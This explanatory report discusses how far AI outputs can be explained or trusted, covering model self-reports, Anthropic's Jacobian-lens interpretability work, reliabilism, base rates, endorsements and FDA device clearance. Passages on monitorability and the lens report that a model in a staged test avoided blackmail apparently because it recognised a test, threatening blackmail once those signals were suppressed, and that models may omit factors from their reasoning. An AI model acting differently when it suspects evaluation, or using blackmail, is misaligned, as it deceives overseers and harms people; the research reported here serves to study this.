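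People who supervise AI systems often have a more practical worry about whether they could tell from the reasoning that something was wrong. Researchers call this monitorability. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and that some model families are much worse in this respect than others. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

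Many researchers think it is unsafe to reward the most capable models for writing more honest reasoning, because the models could learn to write reasoning that only looks acceptable.

### Asking a model for its weights

Hint tests measure what a model mentions without being asked, whereas *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can report on request. Adam Morris, first author on the study of imaginary homes, also worked on this paper, and the two designs are similar.

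The researchers made up preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, the two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The researchers worked out which option the weights favoured and trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character. The training examples never included the weights, and the models couldn't guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

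They then had the models choose between new options and used those choices to calculate the weights each model was using. These correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at any choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
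|---|---|---|
| Original models guessing the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained models after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers gave the models practice by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The last two rows come from 100 new characters for whom the models had been given no example choices, so they had to rely on their existing assumptions about such people. Practice helped there too, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than the weights of particular characters, such as Macbeth.

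Plunkett and colleagues compare the improved scores with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the model figures pool 500 attributes from 100 characters.

Reports can also correlate highly with the actual weights without being precise. Suppose a model could report only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, answering +1 or −1 every time. If the actual weights were spread evenly between −100 and +100, the correlation would still be about 0.87, which is the average size of a weight (50) divided by the standard deviation (57.7). The models' reports clearly contained some information about their preferences, but much of it may have been only whether each weight was positive or negative.

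The experiment also did not show how the models were able to describe their choices accurately. They may have examined their own processing in some sense. Alternatively, the training that taught a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings, without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open. The description would be equally accurate either way, but a model that had only learned matching descriptions might fail to explain decisions for which its training had supplied none.

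### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also compare a model's account with the computation itself. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum's approximate size, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

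Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention this case alongside human choice blindness. It fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory fairly well, because the model described how people usually add numbers, a sound method but not the one it had used.

Other researchers at Anthropic have since asked which internal states a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands a long list of numbers, h, to the next. For each layer the researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the final layer, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

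J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

The model has a fixed way of turning the numbers in its final layer into words. Researchers can use it on earlier layers by applying J first. This gives a ranked list of words that the internal activity makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it ever produces them. J is averaged over many texts, which filters out effects peculiar to any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

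Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The pattern was therefore part of how the model reached its answer, and an explanation that included "spider" as a step would have been correct.

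Only a small part of what a model represents is available for reporting in this way. When Gurnee and colleagues isolated the internal pattern for a concept, the part that the lens picks out typically made up 6–7% of its variation. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in the pattern for a different item before it answered. Swapping only the part that the lens picks out put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

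The part of the model's processing that it can't report still affects what it writes. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The stocking shoppers were also influenced by something they didn't report, but a model is more flexible because some information it normally uses automatically, such as the number of characters in a line, enters the reportable part when a task requires it.

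A model may not report something even when it can. Gurnee and colleagues found questions on which the model had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and then wrote the opening of its answer to favor the other option. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual error or a choice that plainly did not suit the person being described, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. The first result resembles that of the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. But the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after the false choice, so the model's internal activity may have registered a conflict that the model left out of its argument.

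Anthropic was examining its own model, and outsiders have so far confirmed only part of the work. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried the method with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, and described the results in a commentary that Anthropic published. They got similar but weaker results when they swapped concepts before a verbal report, and they reproduced the findings on translation between languages. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks they may have made mistakes or the model may have been less capable. The work persuaded him that models store intermediate steps in a form that researchers can read. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting what a model might be doing but less good at confirming it, with many false positives.

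His doubts matter most for the most alarming findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a staged test much like the one Hinton described, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. The researchers suggest it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out that suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, and that whether it writes such words can itself change how it behaves.

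Researchers who inspect a network can therefore show that an internal state was present and that changing it changes the answer. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, or show that nothing else influenced it. The lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the reportable part, and they decline to claim that monitoring it is enough to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Harmful behavior that training had made automatic might never appear there.

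The lens is also of little use for a network that reads a scan and outputs only a probability, because such a network has no vocabulary. Researchers can inspect it with a method called testing with concept activation vectors. They collect images that show a feature radiologists care about, such as nodules with spiky edges, and a control set that lacks it. They find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then count how often a small step in that direction raises the score for cancer. If it usually does, the network is sensitive to spiky edges, and a radiologist can compare that with what she knows about tumours. But the method tests only the concepts that somebody thought to collect pictures of, so it will not reveal that a network relies on the make of the scanner unless researchers test for that too.

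## Can a reliable record justify believing an output nobody can explain?

Doctors who use a black-box AI system usually have to decide whether to believe its output without a faithful explanation of it. If the system was right in 95 of every 100 past cases, that seems like a good reason to believe it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such reliability justifies belief, although they were originally writing about eyesight and memory.

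### Beliefs that come from reliable processes

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued for it from examples. People think that beliefs based on wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation are unjustified, and that beliefs based on perception, memory or good reasoning are justified. Goldman proposed that the difference is how often each process leads to error. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it in the distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

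Goldman did not require believers to be able to defend their beliefs. Someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can't say why she believes it, but Goldman counts her belief as justified. By his theory, people are also justified in believing that Hinton's handwritten two is a two, even though they can't say how they recognised it. He did not require perfect reliability either, so a justified belief can turn out to be false.

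Even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises, so Goldman also required the premises to be justified. For example, a doctor might conclude that a scan probably shows cancer because the system flagged it and is usually right. That conclusion is justified only if the doctor is justified in believing that the system is usually right.

It is less clear whether the system can be part of the process Goldman had in mind. With some hesitation, he counted only events inside the believer's nervous system. To apply his theory to a scan classifier, we have to either extend the process to include the machine or treat the machine's output as something the doctor reasons from.

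### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. Reliabilism seems to imply that Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thought it was not, because Norman has no reason to think the belief is true and is irresponsible in accepting it.

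Goldman had already considered a slightly different case, in which Jones's parents convincingly but falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are not real. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. To explain why Jones is not justified, Goldman added that a belief is unjustified if another reliable process available to the believer, such as properly weighing evidence he already had, would have led him to give it up. This condition doesn't make Norman's belief unjustified, because he has no evidence against it.

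A hospital could easily put a radiologist in Norman's position. Suppose a software update adds a cancer detector to her image viewer, and she starts believing its results without knowing who made it or whether anyone has tested it. The detector happens to be excellent. If it counts as part of the process that produces her beliefs, simple reliabilism implies that those beliefs are justified. Most people would probably say she has been lucky. Goldman could agree if the radiologist knows that hospitals sometimes install faulty software, because weighing that fact would have stopped her from believing the results.

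Zalabardo rejects BonJour's objection in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, arguing that it relies on a questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require. Wallis also rejects it in *Internalism and Irrationality*, arguing that BonJour wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's own point of view from her psychological processes.

Doctors don't need philosophers to settle this, because a radiologist who has read a good validation study has evidence that the detector is reliable, and Norman had no such evidence about his own source. Goldman allowed for this in a note about a world where wishful thinking usually comes true. If people there learned from experience that wishful thinking was reliable, and based their beliefs on that, he saw no difficulty in calling those beliefs justified.

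Knowing the record therefore answers the objection, but it also changes what justifies the belief. The radiologist is justified not just because the detector is reliable but because she has good evidence that it is, which is the kind of reason BonJour wanted. If her evidence is a study the manufacturer ran on easy cases, she has little justification even if the detector is excellent. A nurse who has never seen any study needs some other reason to think the detector is reliable, such as the hospital's approval.

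### Which record?

The process behind any single judgement belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. She is also identifying a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane), which is usually unreliable. Reliabilism doesn't tell us whether Smith's belief is justified until we know which success rate counts.

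This is the generality problem. Goldman had noticed it himself: a process defined narrowly enough happens only once, so its success rate is either 100% or zero. Conee and Feldman wanted a general rule for choosing the relevant process, because without one, anyone can decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a process that fits the verdict. They found everyday categories too broad. A hasty glance, for example, can tell you that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories didn't provide a rule either, because each act of seeing falls under several of them. Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects of a solution were "worse than bleak".

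A scan classifier's accuracy can be very different for everyone screened and for only the people it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, and the classifier is right about 95% of those with cancer and 95% of those without. It will flag 95 people who have cancer and 495 who don't, so only about 16% of the people it flags have cancer.

| What the doctor believes | Cases | Correct | Success rate |
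|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| That a person has cancer, when the classifier flags the scan | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| That a person does not have cancer, when it clears the scan | 9,410 | 9,405 | 99.9% |

All three rates are correct and come from the same classifier and scans. But a doctor who tells a patient with a flagged scan that the system is right 95% of the time is using the wrong rate for that patient.

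She should use the 16%, because she knows that the classifier flagged the scan. It is less clear how much more detail she should take into account. The patient may also be 82, have a pacemaker and have been scanned on a portable machine. With each added detail, the record fits the patient better but covers fewer people. If the study included 40 flagged patients like this one and the classifier was right about 36 of them, its true success rate for such patients could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%.

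Anyone who judges a system by its record has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, and the number of successes doesn't settle that. This generality problem affects a surgeon's record just as much as a machine's, so it gives no special reason to distrust machines. Imwinkelried offered a practical response when he proposed letting defendants argue that their case lay outside the validation studies of TrueAllele, the DNA program.

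### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adapts Goldman's theory to algorithms. He contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

- **By transparency:** someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the route by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the route.
- **By reliability:** a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators".

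Durán defends the definition by reliability, which he calls computational reliabilism. By "true" he means adequate for the purpose at hand. He counts LIME, the patch-masking method, as a form of transparency. But LIME's explanations are only approximate, so they would often fail to meet the requirement that the person have reasons to believe in the route.

Durán also says that reliability is more than a track record. In his sense, an algorithm is reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs, including in suitable cases that have not yet come up. Two classifiers could each have been right on 950 of the same 1,000 scans and still differ in propensity, because one would do much worse on scans from a new machine. Hinton's argument depends on propensity, because a doctor wants to know how the system will do on the next patient, and experiments can only measure how it did on past cases.

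Reliability indicators are supposed to help close this gap, and Durán describes three types. One type, technical performance, includes accuracy and error rates as well as how developers handled their data and tested for faults. His example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

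Scientific practice is about whether the algorithm uses what experts know about its subject. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. It mapped connections between diseases, genes and drugs using research papers and drug data.

The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. After the researchers proposed baricitinib, others warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on who should receive it.

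No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán admits he has not worked out how to weigh them or what to do when they conflict. That is a serious gap for a hospital whose most accurate system makes little use of medical knowledge.

It is also unclear whether Durán's theory avoids the problem of Norman. His definition in terms of reliability doesn't mention what the user knows, so it would apply to a radiologist who had never heard of any of the indicators. But he also says that people get justification by identifying the indicators. If the radiologist has to know about at least some of them, she has reasons for her belief and is no longer like Norman. Those reasons are available to her, as BonJour wants, even though they are external to the algorithm, as Durán wants.

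### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example of a high score that doesn't justify believing the output is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a score of 0.954 on a measure called the area under the curve.

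This measure is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score for criminality than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán takes it to mean that the network was correct about 95% of the time, which is slightly different. On either reading, the network separated the two groups very well.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

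Durán argues that the network's output justifies no belief about whether anyone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and how people interpret them, and the network had no connection to research on crime. He adds that a false theory can produce accurate predictions, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did. Developers can also raise a network's accuracy by carefully choosing its data and settings.

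Someone who believes in track records could reply that this one was poor. Durán himself doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. The test was also far from realistic, because about 39% of the photographs came from the "criminal" group. If police used the network where one person in 100 was a criminal, and it classified 95% of each group correctly, only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals, as in the cancer example.

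More testing would not solve the problem with the labels, however. The "right answers" came from convictions and wanted lists, so the score measures agreement with courts and police. If they are more suspicious of people with certain faces, those people will be convicted more often, and a network that learns this will score higher. Even a perfect score would only show that the network could predict who gets convicted or wanted. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) ask whether a system predicts the right thing or a poor substitute for it. For cancer classifiers, biopsies provide better labels than radiologists' readings of the same scans, because a high score against those readings again shows only that the system agrees with people.

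The face classifier is therefore a good argument against relying on a score without asking what it measures. It is a weaker argument for requiring explanations, because critics can find the problem with the labels without looking inside the network. Durán goes further, arguing that transparency would not have helped because justifying an output by the functions that produced it is circular. This seems too strong, since a faithful heat map showing that the network was relying on people's collars would have given everyone a good reason to reject the network's outputs. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post hoc explanations could make a similar argument.

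He also allows for discoveries that no theory predicted. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that analyses data without using any medical theory. If it suggested a drug, researchers would not be justified in believing the suggestion from the output alone, but they could be after clinical trials had supported it and they had related it to what they knew about the disease.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

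In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medicine. They argued that a reliable algorithm gives doctors reason to trust its results even if nobody can follow how it reached them. Doctors still have to consider whether acting on a result is right for the patient.

But a doctor may think the result is wrong. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a specialist who recommends one treatment while the system recommends another. She cannot ask the system for its reasons as she could ask a colleague. It is unclear how far she should change her mind, a question philosophers call the reconciliation problem.

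Computational reliabilism suggests that she should defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the doctor is right 85% of the time and the system 90%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- System right, doctor wrong: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135
- Doctor right, system wrong: 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085

When they disagree, the system is right 61% of the time (0.135 ÷ 0.22). She does better by deferring to it, but she should be much less than 90% confident in its answer.

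Suppose she is unusually sure of her diagnosis, and she is right 95% of the time when she is this sure. If the system is still right in about 90% of such cases, it is right in only 32% of the disagreements, so she should stick with her own view. Which of them is more reliable depends on whether we use her overall record or her record when she is sure.

Hatherley similarly objects that whether a doctor or a system performs better may depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, on local patients, or on people with a particular disease. He sees no obvious reason to prefer one comparison, and notes that claims of machines outperforming experts have often proved exaggerated. He concludes that computational reliabilism does not currently solve the problem. But this objection is mostly about missing evidence. A hospital that had compared its doctors with its system on the relevant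 kind of case could have good grounds for telling doctors when to defer to it.

Any such comparison can also go out of date. Developers retrain systems to keep up with changes in patients and equipment, and a retrained system may give a different diagnosis for the same inputs. Suppose the old version was right on 90 of 100 test cases and the new one is right on 93, including only 85 of the original 90. The new version is more accurate overall, but it gets five cases wrong where a doctor may have learned to rely on the system. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a system until they learned how the new version behaved. Typical post hoc explanations don't show what has changed, because they cover only the current version.

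Patients usually receive a decision that a doctor made with a system's help, so what matters most to them is how well the two do together. Ferrario and colleagues treat the doctor and the system as a single process with its own reliability. They focus on complementarity, which means that the two together make fewer errors than either would alone:

errors together < the smaller of (doctor's errors, system's errors)

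A doctor and an AI system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. If the doctor makes 15 errors in 100 cases and the system makes 10, together they must make fewer than 10. Ferrario and colleagues propose using past complementarity as an indicator of reliability, which would give a patient or regulator some reason to believe the joint result.

Ferrario and colleagues regard complementarity, where a doctor and an AI system make fewer errors together than either does alone, as neither necessary nor sufficient. A doctor who accepts every output of a perfect system will make no errors, but the two together can't outperform the system. And if the doctor alone makes 45 errors and the system alone makes 40, they could achieve complementarity by making 39 together, which would still be terrible. Ferrario and colleagues also want the benefit to last through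 updates and to be worth the extra time and effort.

Complementarity seems worth measuring, but it doesn't solve the doctor's problem, since nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known. It is also uncommon. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over 100 studies that found people working with AI on prediction tasks did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### The case for requiring an explanation

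Holm (2023) contrasts two views in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the system has passed tests like those required for medical drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also be offered a post hoc explanation that lets her understand the output. Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because clinical trials have shown that the drugs work.

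Holm defends the Explanation View, but he accepts that validation gives clinicians good reason to think a system is right and may sometimes be enough. His argument is about decisions doctors and patients make together. He discusses an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch in which a black box ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is more likely to work than the others. Holm thinks she needs to know why to make an informed choice.

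Records could give a patient some of what she needs to decide whether to accept an AI system's recommendation. If she takes a drug that nobody fully understands, she can still learn how many people survived with it and without it. But a ranking of treatments also involves a judgement about how much a longer life is worth compared with, say, avoiding an operation. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something she cares about deeply. Follow-up can show whether a prediction of survival was accurate, but not whether the ranking gave the right weight to Hannah's values. No track record could justify her in accepting that part of the recommendation, so she needs to know what goals the system used to rank the treatments.

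The explanation would also have to be good enough to rely on. Critics object that post hoc explanations don't give a system's actual reasons. Holm replies that the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave even though none fits it exactly, so a simplified account of a neural network could be a genuine explanation too. But scientists know from measurements when the gas law is a good approximation, whereas radiology researchers have rarely tested their explanations. Holm agrees that explanation methods must meet the standard of validated scientific models, so they need track records of their own.

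A faithful explanation could also help a doctor decide whether a record applies to her patient. If she knows that a classifier relies on nodules with spiky edges to detect lung cancer, she has reason to doubt its result for a patient whose tumour might not look like that, however good its overall record. Without knowing this, she can't easily tell which differences between her patient and the people in the study matter. Researchers can test the classifier on more groups, but only on groups that they think of and have enough scans from. An unfaithful explanation could persuade her that the record applies when it doesn't.

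## When is it reasonable to trust a system because of its maker, its users or its predecessors?

Most people who use an AI system have never seen a count of how often it is right. A nurse may use a triage program because her hospital approved it, because it resembles the program at her last job, or because it has worked well for her so far. Researchers call it trust transfer when people extend their trust in one thing, such as a hospital, to something connected with it, such as the software the hospital bought. Trust transfer is reasonable if the connection makes the software more likely to be right.

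### People who vouch for a system

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. She can't rely on her own opinions about the subject, because she has none that she trusts. Goldman argued that even if she doesn't know an expert's reasons for a conclusion, she can have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He was disagreeing with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts must be blind.

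Suppose your eyes are closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You would probably believe him until you opened your eyes and saw that he was wearing a blindfold. You would then know that he was unreliable, even though you hadn't checked any of his descriptions.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have about a human expert, and each has a rough counterpart for AI systems.

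| Evidence about a human expert | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The expert's arguments, and how well they stand up to a rival's | Explanations of its outputs |
| Agreement from other experts | Other hospitals that use it, or other systems that give the same answer |
| Appraisals by people who judge experts, including credentials | Regulatory clearance and certificates |
| Interests and biases | Who paid for its tests and who profits from its sale |
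| Past track record | Outputs that somebody later checked against the right answers |

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these, and that laypeople can sometimes check it. Most people today can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that she is an expert. But laypeople seldom get the chance to check a track record. A juror listening to two expert witnesses, for example, can't look up how often each has been right.

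Goldman proposed that a few checked records can support trust in many other people. If some experts have proved themselves, the people they trained and the people they rate highly are probably competent too. He added that some experts are better than others at passing on their skills, or stricter about whom they certify.

An expert's good record is a weaker reason to trust software she recommends than to trust a student she trained. A surgeon teaches her students her methods, but a radiologist who recommends a cancer detector hasn't built her methods into it. Even if she is excellent at reading scans, her recommendation counts as evidence only if she has also tested the detector or seen the results of someone who has.

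The value of a recommendation also depends on how likely she would have been to give it to a bad system. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a detector is good enough to use. A hospital then tests it and approves it, and you know that the hospital's tests pass 90% of good detectors and 20% of bad ones. The chance that this one is good rises to 82%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

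If a second hospital runs an equally good test of its own and also approves the detector, the chance rises to about 95%, provided that the two tests don't tend to make the same mistakes. But if the second hospital simply buys whatever the first one buys, the chance stays at 82%. Goldman proved the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Hospital B's approval adds to hospital A's only if:

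P(B approves | A approves and the detector is good) > P(B approves | A approves and the detector is bad)

If hospital B copies only 40% of hospital A's purchases, but is just as likely to copy a bad one as a good one, B's approval adds no evidence to A's. So when a salesman says that 500 hospitals use his detector, it may be that only one tested it and the others copied its purchase.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative in at least one way. If B chose to copy A because it knows that A tests carefully, B's decision is useful evidence for someone who knew nothing about A, but not for someone who already knows how good A's tests are, as in the example.

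Goldman also advised laypeople to ask who gains. He cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that money distorted anyone's judgement. In either case, a favourable result from a company is weaker evidence, because readers would probably have seen one anyway. If a seller recommends all of its good detectors and 95% of its bad ones, its recommendation raises the chance that the detector in the example is good from 50% to only 51%.

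An endorsement is good evidence when the endorser has seen the system's record and would lose something by being wrong. A hospital meets both conditions if it tested a cancer detector on its own patients and would be held responsible for missed cancers. Without the testing, it would still have a motive to be careful but no record to judge the detector by. The maker has usually seen more of the record than anyone else, but it profits from every sale, so its claims are more trustworthy when buyers can check its figures and punish it for false ones.

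Without those conditions, people have only reputation to rely on. Goldman distinguished real experts from reputational ones, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are. A company can have a reputation in one field because of its success in another. A radiologist can learn very little about a company's mammogram reader from the fame of its chatbot.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to this approach, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts disagree. The nurse has an easier task than Goldman's juror, however, because she isn't choosing between two rival witnesses. She can ask whether her hospital tested the program on its own patients and what it found, and she can recognise the lack of an answer without understanding neural networks.

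### Repeated good experience

People also come to trust a system by using it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device without finding out how it works. Shen argues that being able to run a black-box model is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpreting it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

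The argument is more technical than the pacemaker example suggests. Shen says that trust is incomplete until people specify what they are trusting a system to do, such as detect pneumonia in the patients of a particular hospital. Deciding whether to trust it then means estimating the probability that it will do that, given the evidence. Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- **Level 0:** people don't know that the model exists.
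- **Level 1:** they know about it and have a limited ability to run it.
- **Level 2:** they can run it whenever they like, on any data.
- **Level 3:** they can also see how it reaches its outputs.

Shen concludes that level 2 access is sufficient, because it lets someone test the model on exactly the job it is supposed to do. Level 3 alone is often not enough, because the behaviour of a complicated program is hard to predict from reading its code. Similarly, doctors want trials of a drug even when they have a convincing theory of how it works.

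But a tester who can run a model also needs the right answers to check its outputs against. Shen counts the use of Google Translate as level 2 access. A woman who knows no Finnish could use it to translate letters into Finnish all day without learning whether the translations were any good. A hospital could run a cancer detector on a million old scans and learn nothing about its accuracy if it didn't know which patients had cancer. Shen concedes that establishing trust in practice can take enormous effort. Much of that effort goes into collecting suitable cases with known answers.

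The claim that level 2 access is necessary does not fit the pacemaker example. The patient can't run her pacemaker at will, since she can't put her heart through dangerous rhythms to see how the device responds. She sees only what it does in the situations that happen to arise. If that justifies her trust, people don't need level 2 access to trust a system. Shen limits the claim to "many real problems", and allows that any evidence about a model's behaviour can help. The weaker claim that somebody must have tested the device thoroughly, though not necessarily the patient, seems right. She can rely on the engineers and cardiologists who tested it, provided they meet the conditions for a good endorsement.

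A patient's own experience with her pacemaker is some evidence about it, because she can tell immediately from her pulse whether it is working. But a radiologist who uses a cancer detector every day may not learn for months that it missed a tumour, and may never learn if the patient goes to another hospital. The radiologist could become comfortable with the detector just because nobody has told her about its errors.

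Even with immediate feedback, one person's experience can rule out only fairly common errors. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is:

0.95ⁿ

A system that errs in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 cases and about a 5% chance of making none in 60. A user who has checked 20 outputs and found no mistakes so has little reason to think that the error rate is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n, so she would need about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. If a pacemaker fails in one patient in 10,000, no patient could discover this from her own experience.

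Experience with a system can correct misplaced initial trust. According to research that Shen summarises, people tend to start with too much faith in automated systems, then base their trust on performance as they gain experience. Trust between people tends to develop the other way, from reliability towards faith. But users can learn only from the conditions they have met. Before Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed, its pilots continued to rely on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. They could have learned little about how the autopilot behaved with a broken altimeter from flights with working ones, however many they had flown.

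### Clearance by equivalence

In the United States, a medical device can legally reach the market because it resembles an earlier one. The usual route is the 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which regulators call the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides in roughly these steps:

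1. The maker names a predicate.
2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use.
3. It compares their technology. Any differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. If the technology differs, the maker has to submit data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
5. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device, which can then serve as a predicate for others.

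A device with low to moderate risk and no predicate can instead go through De Novo classification, which creates a category that later devices can use. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Of the 1,614 authorisations on the list, 96.2% were 510(k) clearances. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covered the 952 devices on the market by mid-2024.

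| Route | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time, devices to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 134 days |
| De Novo classification | 40 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 349 days |

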